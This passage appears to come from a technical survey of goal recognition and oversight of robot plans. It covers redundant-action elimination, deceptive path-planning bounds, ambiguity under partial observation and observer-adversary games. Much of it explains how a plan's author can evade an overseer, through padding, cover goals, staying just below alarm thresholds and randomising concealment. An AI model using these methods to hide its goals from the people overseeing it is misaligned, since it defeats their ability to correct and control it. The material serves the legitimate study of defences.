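The overseer can now simulate the six-action plan and compare its final state with that of the original. The only difference is that the original leaves the store-room unlocked. The chair actions cancel out, and looking changes nothing in the model. Unlocking is therefore the only action whose lasting effect the declared goal does not explain, so the overseer should ask about it first. If opening the store-room is the author's true goal, then much of the linen delivery is padding that hides it.

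Comparing only final states would miss a plan that unlocks the store-room and locks it again on the way back, because the two actions cancel out even though the room was open in between. The overseer should therefore also compare the intermediate states.

The robot could instead run the six-action version. An author who wants only the declared goal loses nothing, and the overseer does not have to decide why the other four actions were there. However, elimination can also remove precautions. If a robot unlocks the store-room for a good reason and locks it afterwards, the algorithm will delete the locking unless the goal requires a locked door. The overseer should add such conditions to the goal before running the elimination, then check the shortened plan against the rules again.

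### When greedy removal is not enough

The greedy algorithm needs time proportional to n² × p, where n is the number of actions in the plan and p is the largest number of preconditions that any action has. A run took less than a second on average in the tests by Nakhost and Müller. They also give a four-action plan in which the algorithm finds nothing to remove, although three of the actions are unnecessary. Facts p and q hold at the start, and the goal is for p, q and r to hold at the end:

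- The first action makes k true but p false.
- The second makes p true again but q false.
- The third makes r true.
- The fourth needs k and makes q true again.

Only the third action is necessary, but the algorithm puts back every action it tries removing. When it removes the first, the fourth becomes impossible, so nothing makes q true again after the second makes it false. Removing only the second or only the fourth also leaves a fact false. A plan may therefore still contain surplus actions when greedy removal finds none.

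Trying every group of actions would catch this case, but ten actions already have 1,024 subsets, and 100 actions have more than 10³⁰. Finding the minimal reduction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the plan. Nakhost and Müller prove this using simplified planning tasks in which actions never make a fact false. Deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is NP-hard even for these tasks. They build one long plan by listing every action that is possible at the start, then every action that is possible after those, and so on for k rounds. Any plan of at most k actions can be produced by deleting actions from this list without reordering the rest. A fast algorithm for finding the minimal reduction of the long plan would therefore also quickly decide whether a plan of at most k actions exists.

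A plan may leave some actions unordered, so that a robot can take them in any sequence. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, show that deciding whether even one action can be removed from such a plan is NP-complete if the overseer may add ordering constraints to repair the plan afterwards.

Exact methods usually work on ordered plans in practice. In *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014) turn the problem into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each action. Each action that stays must have its preconditions met by the starting state or by an earlier action that also stays, and no remaining action may undo them in between. A solver then finds the valid set of actions to remove that has the greatest total cost.

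*Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2023) uses an ordinary planner instead. At each position in the original plan, the planner may take the action at its usual cost or skip it at no cost, and the lowest-cost solution is the minimal reduction. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025) reports that this approach solved 688 of 700 cases within 30 minutes each, while the method based on the logical formula solved 687. Many of these plans had hundreds of actions, and some had thousands.

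One reason for this success is that many actions are easy to prove necessary. If only one action in the plan achieves a fact that the goal needs, every reduction must keep that action, and the same reasoning then applies to its preconditions. An extended version of this test proved that over 85% of the actions in an average plan were necessary. In five of the 17 domains, it proved every action necessary, so no search was needed. An overseer can use this test to quickly identify actions that the declared goal explains, at least given the rest of the plan.

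Greedy removal also did well in the tests by Balyo and colleagues, where it removed as much plan cost as the exact method in 18 of 26 combinations of planner and domain. But those plans came from planners set up to produce plans quickly, so the result is only weak evidence of how greedy removal would do on plans that an adversary has written. The exact method is fast enough that an overseer who suspects deception should probably use it.

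### Surplus actions in honest plans

Plans often contain unnecessary actions even when nobody is hiding a goal. In the 2025 tests by Salerno and colleagues, the average share of redundant actions was about 4% in plans from the planners LAMA and BFWS, 12% in those from Madagascar, and 23% in those from YAHSP3. Four plans that Madagascar produced for a data-network problem averaged 57%, while plans in several other domains had no redundant actions.

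The 2023 experiments give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. Removing actions lowered the cost of 283 plans out of 700, by an average of 5.4%. An overseer who stopped every plan with a surplus action would have stopped at least 40% of the 700 plans, although no adversary had written any of them. A surplus action with a lasting, unexplained effect is better evidence, but nobody has measured how often honest plans contain one.

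Another experiment comes closer to the situation of an overseer who knows only part of a plan's purpose. Salerno and colleagues kept each plan but deleted some of its goals, as if someone were reusing the plan for a smaller task. They then counted the actions that could not contribute to the remaining goals, even indirectly. These made up 0.7% of actions with all the goals kept, 12% with three-quarters, 24% with half and 41% with a quarter. So if a plan's author declares only some of its goals, the actions that serve the others may show up as surplus. The 41% probably overstates the effect, because the researchers rounded down the number of goals kept. Tasks with three or fewer goals were therefore left with none at the one-quarter level, which made every action useless.

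The share also varied greatly between domains. It was only 0.5%, even with a quarter of the goals, in a domain where an agent must visit the squares of a grid, probably because each move puts the agent where the next move starts. This simple test would therefore miss most detours by a robot that only travels.

### Purposes that elimination cannot expose

Even the exact methods miss some detours, because they only delete actions and never replace them with better ones. Suppose the robot at (4,6) goes one square right, six down and five left to reach the restricted machine at (0,0). This takes 12 moves instead of 10, but the route never visits a square twice, so deleting any move breaks it. The plan is perfectly justified, and only comparing its length with that of the shortest route reveals the two wasted moves.

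Deleting unnecessary actions cannot remove every kind of waste from a plan, so Nakhost and Müller also search for shortcuts through states close to those in the plan. They scored each plan by dividing the best cost found by the plan's own cost, then added up the scores. For plans from the ARVAND planner in four domains, deletion alone raised the total from 81 to 110, while deletion combined with the search raised it to 167, so deletion alone left much of the waste in those plans.

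A more serious limit is that the author may supply the declared goal. Suppose the linen plan's author adds a goal of recording the temperature in the store-room. The robot must now unlock the store-room, go in, take the reading and return to the corridor. If the overseer removes the unlocking, the robot cannot get in to take the reading, so the declared goal fails and the algorithm restores the action. The chair and noticeboard actions are still removed, but the unlocking is not flagged. The plan now fits both an honest errand and an attempt to leave the room open, and even complete observation cannot always show which one the author intends. Requiring authors to declare their goals therefore helps only if the overseer also examines those goals.

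Language models can check a plan without a formal model of every action, but they may miss steps that seem ordinary. *VerifyLLM* (2025) combines a language model with formal logic to compare a plan with a description of the task. In its example, a plan for making tea includes pouring the tea twice and omits adding a tea bag. The corrected plan fixes both errors but keeps "check timer", which elimination would delete if the formal model gave it no effect.

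*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) looks more directly at purpose. Its checker keeps each part of an instruction only if that part has a legitimate purpose and no harmful outcome, then looks for harmful combinations of the remaining parts. The planner must later explain how its plan avoids harm, but the system hides this explanation from the judge so that a persuasive account cannot make up for an unsafe plan. This is a sensible precaution against a deceptive author, but taking a temperature reading would still count as a legitimate purpose for unlocking the store-room. A rule that the store-room must be locked whenever the robot returns to its dock would stop the plan without any judgement about purpose, provided that someone had thought to write it.

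## Proofs of what an observer can and cannot infer

When no rule settles the matter, the overseer has to infer the plan's goal, and mathematical results show how much it can infer. The most reassuring result assumes that the overseer sees every move, knows each move's cost and has the true goal on its list of candidates. If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee weakens or disappears.

### How close a robot can get before its goal shows

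In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina classify each step of a route by the probabilities an observer would assign to the candidate goals at that step. A step is truthful if the true goal is more probable than every other candidate. Otherwise it is deceptive, even if the true goal is tied for most probable. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step, after which the true goal stays most probable until the end of the route.

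If all candidates start with equal probability, every route is deceptive at its start, where the candidates tie, and truthful at its end, where the observer sees the robot stop. In between, it can switch back and forth. Suppose a robot bound for the restricted machine H steps left from (4,6) to (3,6), where H has a probability of 0.88. Two steps right then lower that probability to 0.12. The route's last deceptive point therefore comes after H has first been the most probable candidate.

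An observer can still rely on distance. The radius of maximum probability is the distance from a goal within which that goal is the most probable, whatever route the robot took. Masters and Sardina prove that the last deceptive point on any route to the true goal is at least this far from the goal, because every position inside the radius is truthful by definition.

The useful part is a formula for the radius that doesn't require any probabilities. For a goal g, another candidate g′ and a start s,

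r = (c(g, g′) + c(s, g) − c(s, g′)) / 2

where c is the optimal cost between two places. With more candidates, the observer calculates r for each g′ and takes the smallest result.

To see why this works, suppose that g′ is at least as probable as g when the robot is at n. By the position-only formula, the cost difference for g′ is then no larger than the one for g:

c(n, g′) − c(s, g′) ≤ c(n, g) − c(s, g)

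Travelling between g and g′ by way of n can't be shorter than travelling directly, so

c(g, g′) ≤ c(n, g) + c(n, g′)

Combining the two lines gives c(g, g′) ≤ 2c(n, g) − c(s, g) + c(s, g′), which rearranges to c(n, g) ≥ r. Any place where another goal ties or leads is therefore at least r away from g. This argument assumes that a journey costs the same in both directions, which may not hold if a door locks behind the robot.

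On the hospital floor, H and the charging point B are 8 moves apart and each is 10 moves from the start, so the radius of H is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. The two goals tie at (4,0), which is exactly 4 moves from H, so no larger radius would be correct. The robot needs 10 units of progress to reach H, and deception can last for at most 6 of those units. H then moves ahead of B and stays ahead from then on, with at least three moves left.

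The theorem limits how close the robot can get to its goal while still deceiving the observer, but not how long it can wander. The robot could circle (5,2) for any length of time without contradicting the theorem. Masters and Sardina compare a route whose last deceptive point comes at step 312, with 200 steps left, and another whose last deceptive point comes at step 203, with only 10 left. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets much closer to its goal before the deception ends.

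Inside the radius, the theorem guarantees only that H ranks first. With many candidates, H's probability could still be well below a half. H also ranks first when a robot is just passing by, so the theorem rules out certain missed alarms but not false alarms. The theorem doesn't cover positions outside the radius, as Masters and Sardina stress in their later paper on navigation. H can lead there too, as it does at (3,6), nine moves away. They add that the radius measures travel cost, so a robot just across a wall from the machine may still be outside it.

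The layout of the building determines the radius. A second charging point at (2,0) would reduce the radius of H to 2, and deception could then last for 8 of the 10 units. If a shortest route to some other candidate passes through H, the radius is 0. The robot can then reach the machine with the two goals still tied, and only stopping there reveals its goal. A later section covers how designers can change a layout to reveal goals sooner, using a related measure called worst-case distinctiveness.

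### When different plans leave the same record

An observer whose sensors miss part of what happens may never be able to identify the goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, study an observer who knows the domain and the candidate goals but receives only a signal after each action, and different actions can produce the same signal. The observer keeps a belief state, the set of all states that fit the signals so far. After each new signal, the observer works out which actions could have produced it from each state in the set, and the states those actions lead to become the new set.

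A plan is k-ambiguous if it reaches the true goal and the final belief state leaves at least k candidate goals possible. A goal remains possible if it holds in at least one state in that belief state.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) illustrate belief states with toy blocks in an earlier version of the paper. Sensors on the table and the gripper show whether the robot has picked up, put down, stacked or unstacked a block, but not which block. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table and the candidate goals are A on B, B on C, and C on A. The robot picks up a block and stacks it on another. After the first signal, the robot could be holding any of the three blocks. After the second, six arrangements are possible, and each candidate goal holds in a different one. The plan is 3-ambiguous even though it contains no padding, since each of these goals takes at least two actions.

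The order of actions can also affect what an observer can infer. In the 2019 paper, informants at a port know the initial stock and can tell when workers load a crate or receive new cargo, but can't identify the crates. The informants can deduce which sensitive crate was loaded if the port loads it before taking delivery of anything else, but not if the delivery comes first. Both plans have the same cost and leave the dock in the same condition.

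No recogniser can overcome this kind of ambiguity, because its answer can depend only on the record. If plans for three different goals leave the same record, the recogniser has to treat them identically, and naming any one goal would be wrong for the other two. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that even an observer with unlimited computing power identifies the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k.

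That bound requires the observer to have no prior reason to favour any of the k goals. If eight in ten previous plans were for A on B, guessing A on B again could be right 80% of the time. The bound also requires the record to be equally likely under each of the goals, which Kulkarni and colleagues achieve by choosing among them at random. An author who picked the most convenient plan for the true goal could give it away, because the observer could work out which plan would be most convenient for each candidate.

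An overseer with a complete written plan knows the final state, so the belief state contains one state. Several goals can then remain possible only if the plan achieves all of them. The linen plan is 2-ambiguous in this way if the candidate goals are "linen in the ward" and "store-room unlocked", because both are true at the end. Better sensors would not show which one the author wanted. In the blocks example, a camera that identified each block would resolve the ambiguity by leaving only one possible arrangement. A robot's log should therefore name the objects the robot handles, not just record "pick up item" and "place item".

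### When the agent may not be rational

Cost-based recognition assumes that agents tend to prefer lower-cost plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what an observer can infer without any such assumption.

A reward function represents what an agent wants by giving every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. A planner represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including its biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state. The observer sees only the policy and must infer the reward function and planner from it.

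Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows the whole policy perfectly cannot determine the reward function from it. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, namely one that produces this policy whatever the reward. A robot that walks straight to H might therefore have the goal of reaching H, the goal of reaching B, or no goal at all.

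One might hope to rule out such strange explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy:

- The planner always produces the observed policy, and every reward is 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else.
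- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are those of the previous explanation multiplied by −1.

Each of the three explanations needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. The three are therefore among the simplest explanations, but they reveal nothing about the goal. Simplicity also can't separate the true explanation from its opposite, in which the agent wants the reverse of its true goal and pursues it as badly as possible. Both produce the same policy, and the two reversals add very little code.

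The cost-based formulas have the same symmetry. At (2,1), plain exponential weights give H a probability of 0.98 if β is 1, which makes lower-cost plans more likely, and 0.02 if β is −1, which describes an agent that prefers wasteful plans. The robot's moves are the same in both cases, so the observer has to assume the sign of β.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the claim that behaviour alone is insufficient. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. They conjecture, with only qualitative arguments, that the true explanation is much more complex than the three trivial ones. One objection is that the shortest description of a policy may consist of the true planner and the true reward function. The trivial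 explanations would then contain the true one plus a few extra lines, so the true one would be shorter. The difference would be tiny, though, and a different programming language could reverse it.

These results don't rule out goal recognition in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer what someone wants. They point out that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. An overseer can safely assume that someone who wants a robot at H won't write a plan that keeps it away from H, but can much less safely assume that this person wants the robot to get there efficiently.

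An observer can use examples of past behaviour instead of assuming that an agent acts efficiently. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate model of behaviour for each candidate goal, using recordings of agents pursuing it. In one example, a person could be going to a grocery store or to work. The person usually goes to the store through a park to the north, although setting off east would be just as quick. If the person sets off east, a method based on distance rates both destinations as equally likely, but a model that has learned the habit rates work as more likely.

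In grid experiments with such habits, GRAIL identified goals almost perfectly, while a method that expected optimal behaviour did little better than chance. Elhadad and colleagues also tested something close to useless padding by adding pointless turns before every action, which left the route unchanged. With six candidate goals and 30% of the route visible, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the other method. With two candidates and 10% of the route visible, GRAIL had no advantage (0.80 against 0.83).

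The recordings are labelled with the agent's actual goal, which behaviour alone can't reveal. An overseer is unlikely to have labelled recordings of a secretive author's plans. Even if the overseer had some, the author could pad the next plan differently.

Masters and Sardina take another approach in their recogniser for irrational agents. They prove that the 2010 formula becomes more confident in its leading goal when the agent wastes the same number of moves whichever goal it has, as in the 20-move loop earlier. In one of their examples, a zigzagging agent first makes one goal 98% probable, and a few steps later makes another 99% probable. Their recogniser becomes less confident when behaviour looks wasteful. It starts with a rationality measure:

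RM = the largest value of c(s, g) / c(g, O) over all candidate goals g

As before, c(g, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for g that includes the observations. The measure is 1 if the agent's behaviour is optimal for at least one candidate, and falls towards 0 as waste increases. The recogniser weights each goal by exp(−βΔ), where β = RM^γ. The overseer chooses γ, which controls how quickly confidence drops.

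The table shows how this works for a robot that ends up at (2,1), three moves from H, if γ is 2.

| Route to (2,1) | Moves made | Rationality measure | β | Probability of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 7 | 10/10 = 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Via (4,2) to (6,2) and back | 11 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a 20-move loop | 31 | 10/34 = 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Masters and Sardina prove that their recogniser always ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula, so H still ranks first inside its radius. But an alarm set to go off at 90% would miss both padded routes, and a robot that wastes enough moves can push the probability below any such threshold. An overseer who uses this recogniser should therefore also watch the ranking, and should treat a low rationality measure near a restricted machine as a warning in itself. Masters and Sardina similarly propose using low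 confidence to flag possible deception.

The measure, like the cost differences, does not reveal a detour towards B until the robot turns back. When the robot first reaches (6,2), the measure is still 1 and the recogniser gives B a probability of 0.98. In their work on suspicious behaviour, Masters and colleagues say that goal recognition can flag non-rational behaviour but cannot offer a solution.

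### When the true goal is not on the list

Masters and Sardina give an example of a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. The observer sees the cook heat the oven, which none of these dishes needs. Masters and Sardina count this as irrational because it is wasteful for every candidate dish. Another explanation is that the cook is baking bread and the observer's list of possible dishes is incomplete.

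An unlisted goal lowers the rationality measure only if pursuing it takes the agent off the shortest paths to the listed goals. Suppose the author's true goal is to have the robot at a medicine cabinet at (4,9), three squares above the start. After three moves up, the robot is 13 moves from both H and B, so the measure drops to 10/16 = 0.63. The overseer can see that something is wrong, but the recogniser can't identify the cabinet as the goal.

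Now suppose the cabinet is at (8,3). The robot gets there by moving four squares right and three down, which is also the start of a shortest route to B. The rationality measure stays at 1, and the probability of B rises above 0.999. The overseer sees nothing wrong until the robot stops three squares short of the charging point, and by then it has reached its goal. The radius of maximum probability doesn't help either, because the overseer can't calculate a radius around an unlisted goal.

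Harmless goals missing from the list cause the opposite problem. If the overseer has forgotten a charging point at (2,0), a robot on its way there will look as if it is heading for H.

Adding "something else" to the list of candidate goals is difficult because cost-based recognition requires the cost of a plan for each candidate, and "something else" has no location and no optimal plan. The overseer would have to invent a likelihood for it, and the results would depend heavily on that number. GRAIL doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs recordings for each goal and Elhadad and colleagues tested it only with fixed lists of goals.

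### Who pays for padding

People who walk to a destination spend their own time and effort on every detour, so it is reasonable to assume they usually avoid unnecessary ones. Someone who writes a plan for a robot may lose nothing when the robot makes extra moves. If so, a long plan for H is no less likely than a short one, and the cost difference provides little or no evidence about the goal. In the formulas, this means setting β close to zero, which makes the posterior almost the same as the prior. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding, but it challenges the main assumption behind cost-based recognition.

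Some evidence doesn't depend on how much effort the moves take or who bears that burden. A plan to reach H must bring the robot to H, and a plan to build a tower of blocks must achieve that tower's landmarks.

Deception may add a tolerable burden even for plan authors who must bear it themselves. Masters and Sardina generated routes for 50 problems on video-game maps. The optimal routes had an average path cost of 215.9. The lowest-cost routes that stayed deceptive all the way to the radius averaged 248.7, or 15% more, while routes that first visited a false destination averaged 74% more. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues with partial observation, 3-ambiguous plans were 21% to 28% longer than optimal ones, depending on the domain. On the hospital floor, deception can add no moves at all. A robot that goes straight down from (4,6) to (4,0) and then left to H takes a shortest route, and the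 goals stay tied for the first six moves.

Time limits restore some of the pressure to be efficient. Each column the robot moves to the right of column 4 adds two moves to its trip to H. With a limit of 10 moves, it can't go right at all, so the position-only probability of H never falls below 0.5. With 12 moves, the robot can reach column 5 and lower that probability to 0.12, and with 14 it can reach column 6 and lower it to 0.02. A strict limit therefore prevents the robot from making B look like the better explanation, but it can't prevent a tie. The overseer has to set the limit, because the plan's author could include time for padding.

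A battery similarly limits total padding. However, a robot with a low battery has a good reason to visit a charging point, so long plans can make charging a more believable cover goal.

Surplus actions also give the plan more chances to fail. If a robot completes each handling action correctly 95% of the time, ten extra ones reduce the chance that the whole plan succeeds by 40%. Current models often fail at handling objects, so an author who wants the plan to work will probably avoid extra handling actions. Walking is much more reliable, so the risk of failure gives the author little reason to avoid detours on foot.

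The risk of discovery works in the same way. If each visibly wasteful move carries a 2% chance that someone stops the robot, the robot has only a 67% chance of completing a 20-move loop, so even an author who doesn't care about the robot's time has a reason to avoid the loop. A detour that looks like an efficient trip to the charging point carries less risk. The threat of discovery may therefore lead authors to replace useless padding with cover goals, which are harder to detect.

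An overseer who controls access to the robot could also charge authors for the robot's time. Surplus moves would then cost the author something, which would make the rationality assumption more plausible. A small charge would probably not deter someone with a valuable hidden goal, especially where the most misleading route is also one of the shortest.

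## Game theory of an overseer and an adversary who expect each other

An author who knows the overseer's rule can write a plan that stays just within it. If the alarm goes off when the probability of H reaches 90%, a plan that never raises it above 89% will always pass. An author who always conceals goals in the same way is also vulnerable, because an overseer who knows the method can look for traces of it. Game theory studies such decisions, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

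### Rerunning a known method of concealment

Suppose an author always sends the robot to the wrong side of the hospital floor first. A robot bound for H goes through (6,2), and a robot bound for B goes through (2,2). At (6,2), the position-only formula gives H a probability of only 0.02. An overseer who knows the author's method can run it once for each candidate goal and compare the resulting routes with the one the robot took. Only H produces a route through (6,2), so the detour towards B reveals that the goal is H.

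*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes this attack on its own algorithm for k-ambiguous plans, whose observations fit at least k candidate goals through the end of the plan. In the book's setting, the robot hides its goal and the observer is the adversary. The observer needs a copy of the algorithm that it can run with any goal as input. Even if a record fits k goals, the observer can identify the true one if the algorithm would have produced that record for only that goal.

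Their remedy is to randomize some of the algorithm's choices, so that rerunning it no longer singles out one goal. This version gives the 1/k bound described earlier, which holds even if the observer knows about the randomness, provided that the candidate goals are independent.

Rerunning is less conclusive when honest people use the robot too. Suppose 1% of plans come from the author who hides H in this way, and the rest are honest trips to B along randomly chosen shortest routes. About 43% of those routes pass through (6,2), so a robot seen there has only a 2.3% chance of being bound for H.

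To exploit an overseer's blind spots, an adversary has to know where they are. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) shows how to compute plans that hide a goal from one observer while revealing it to another, assuming that the planner knows both observers' sensors. In its example, factories A and B hold two packages each, and a truck must deliver two of the four. Neither observer can identify individual packages, but one can look up which factory each package came from. If the truck loads both packages from A, that observer knows which two they are, while the other still has six possible pairs. An overseer may therefore benefit from keeping a record that adversaries don't know about.

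### Games between a planner and an observer

A game model specifies the players, their available moves, what they know when they move, and their payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. These strategies are often mixed, meaning players choose their moves at random with particular probabilities.

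Braynov proposed an early zero-sum model in *Adversarial Planning and Plan Recognition* (2006). As Lisý and colleagues describe it, an attacker moves through a graph of possible attack steps towards one of a few targets. On each turn, the observer can remove one connection from the graph, much as an overseer might lock a door ahead of a robot. Both players know the full state of the game and move simultaneously, and Braynov argues that rational players would choose the Nash equilibrium. The model needs a separate recogniser to estimate the attacker's plan, and the paper reports no experiments.

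In the model that Lisý and colleagues presented in 2012, neither player sees the other's moves. At each step the attacker takes the next action of a plan, and the observer chooses one of several detector settings. The observer then receives a report of the attacker's action, which may be wrong. The attacker learns nothing during the game. When the plan is complete, the attacker receives

payoff = value of the plan / (1 + number of actions correctly observed)

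and the observer loses the same amount. A plan worth 86 therefore pays 43 if the observer correctly sees one action, and 21.5 if the observer correctly sees three.

The Nash equilibrium of this game specifies which settings the observer should use and which plans a rational attacker might choose. In one example, plans A, B and C are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the attacker, and the observations give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks C. Weighting each probability by the plan's value gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5, which still favours C. Lisý and colleagues reason that a rational attacker would never choose C, since A and B are worth more, so they pick B, the more probable of the two.

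That conclusion is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of what the attacker wants. If C is worth 10 to the attacker, the observer has rejected the right answer despite good evidence for it.

The model was tested on a simulated computer network with 12 attack actions and more than 150,000 possible plans. The attacker's true plan ranked first in 38.6% of runs, and its median rank was 5. This is impressive with so many possible plans, but the test favoured the recogniser because the researchers used five plans that their own algorithm had rated as likely choices for a rational attacker. The recogniser did worst against the plan rated least likely of the five.

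*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) models an observer who acts on each guess about an adversary's target. The adversary crosses a map to reach a target drawn at random from a list. The observer knows the list, the odds and the adversary's position, but not the target. At each step, the adversary moves to a neighbouring place while the observer chooses a target to protect, and the adversary does not see that choice. The observer gains d for every step the adversary takes, plus q if it is protecting the right target, and loses u when the adversary arrives. The adversary's payoffs are the negatives of the observer's.

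The solution is the max-min strategy, which gives the observer the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the adversary does. In a zero-sum game, this equals the observer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The solution covers only observer strategies that depend on the adversary's current position, so it can be found with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Whether an observer could do better by using the adversary's whole route is an open question.

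The hospital floor example shows how an adversary can exploit a fixed recogniser in this game. Suppose d and u are 0 and q is 10, as in the tests by Ang and colleagues, and H and B are equally likely. The table gives the observer's average score against a robot bound for H. A robot bound for B would give the same scores on mirror-image routes.

| Observer's rule | Down column 4, then left (10 moves) | Right, down column 5, then left (12 moves) |
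| --- | --- | --- |
| Always protect the more probable goal | 65 | 40 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 60 |
| Protect the more probable goal 9 times in 14 | 54.3 | 54.3 |

All three observers toss a coin when the goals tie, as they do in column 4. The observer that always protects the more probable goal does well against the robot that takes a shortest route, scoring 65. Its score falls to 40 on the other route, which is two moves longer, because the robot makes seven moves from column 5, where this observer protects B. The coin toss guarantees at least 50 because the robot needs at least 10 moves. The third rule guarantees 54.3, since no other route to H gives the observer a lower score.

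Padding hurts the adversary in this game because every step gives the observer another chance to protect the right target. Against the coin toss, a 20-move loop lowers the adversary's payoff by 100. An overseer who reads a written plan doesn't get extra chances when the plan is longer.

In one of their own grids, also with two equally likely targets, Ang and colleagues calculated an expected score of 30.0 for the observer. Letting the observer first add a penalty of 10 to three connections raised the score to 43.3, or to 40.0 with an approximate method of choosing the connections. The higher scores may partly reflect penalties the adversary incurred rather than better recognition.

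A defender who sends guards to a target may be unable to redirect them later. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) models the choice of when to commit as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses a route, and the defender decides how much of each possible route to watch before choosing a target to protect. The defender's payoff is the probability of protecting the right target in time, which falls as the attacker gets closer.

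In one example, each of two equally likely targets has a direct route of length 3 and an indirect route of length 4, and the indirect routes share their first half. Suppose a correct choice by the defender succeeds with a probability proportional to the attacker's remaining distance. In equilibrium, the attacker takes the direct routes two-thirds of the time, and the defender commits before the attacker moves, also two-thirds of the time. If a correct choice is instead certain to succeed when the remaining distance is 3 or more, the attacker uses the indirect routes at least half the time, and the defender always commits at the start and so has to guess. Waiting for evidence doesn't help the defender if the attacker can keep both targets equally likely until it is too late to act.

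If an overseer publishes its rules, an adversary can study them before writing a plan. Security researchers call this a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy and the attacker observes it before responding. Systems based on this model have helped to protect Los Angeles airport and to schedule US air marshals, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014). The paper proves that, under a natural restriction, the defender's best strategy in such a game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has been watching. This suggests that an overseer could safely publish how often it inspects plans, though not which plans it will inspect. But the result doesn't always hold if the attacker can strike several targets, and these games involve no goal recognition.

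### Acting on expected harm

None of these models includes honest users. Every player who moves towards a target is an attacker, so the observer can never stop someone harmless by mistake. An overseer of robots would probably make that mistake more often than any other.

*Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) ranks explanations by their expected loss to the observer, which is each explanation's probability multiplied by its loss. For example, a sequence of computer commands might fit both a common, harmless purpose and a rarer plan to take down the system. An observer who considers only the most probable purpose will ignore the dangerous one. The algorithm assumes that the agent doesn't react to being watched, but weighting probability by loss also makes sense against hostile authors.

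Suppose that missing a harmful plan costs 100 and wrongly stopping a harmless one costs 5. If a plan is harmful with probability p, allowing it costs 100p on average and stopping it costs 5(1 − p). The overseer should stop the plan when

100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

The overseer should therefore stop a plan that has a 95% chance of being harmless.

Now suppose harmful and harmless plans look identical. If 10% of plans are harmful, the average loss is 10 from allowing a plan and 4.50 from stopping it, so the overseer stops them all. No harmful plan succeeds, but nine out of ten stopped plans are harmless. If only 1% are harmful, the average loss is 1 from allowing a plan and 4.95 from stopping it, so the overseer allows them all, including the harmful ones.

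The 1/k bound is therefore less useful to an adversary than it seems. If a record fits k equally probable goals and only one is harmful, the overseer should stop the plan whenever k is less than 21. An adversary who leaves the overseer with three equally likely explanations has hidden the goal, but the overseer will still stop the plan.

Potential adversaries can react to the overseer's policy. If the overseer stops every plan, they have no reason to submit a harmful one, and if the overseer stops none, more of them may try. With enough potential adversaries, the share of harmful plans settles at 4.8%, where the overseer expects to lose as much by allowing a plan as by stopping it. The overseer then stops just enough plans that an adversary expects no net gain from trying. If an adversary gains 50 from a successful plan and loses 10 from a stopped one, the overseer has to stop five-sixths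 of all plans, including honest ones. If the adversary loses 950 instead, stopping 5% is enough. Such a heavy penalty is fair only if the overseer can tell guilty authors from honest ones after stopping a plan.

Checking plans could help honest users more directly. If a check costs 1 and always reveals a harmful plan, it costs less than allowing the plan when p is above 1%, and less than stopping it when p is below 80%. When 10% of plans are harmful, checking each one lowers the average cost from 4.50 to 1 and lets honest plans go ahead.

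### Measuring how much actions reveal

An agent can also hide its goal without a model of a particular observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their measure is the information that an agent's actions give about its goal when the observer already knows the agent's state:

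I(A; G | S) = the average of log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)]

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s if its goal is g, and π₀(a | s) is the average of that probability over all goals. The formula averages over the goals, states and actions that occur when the agent acts.

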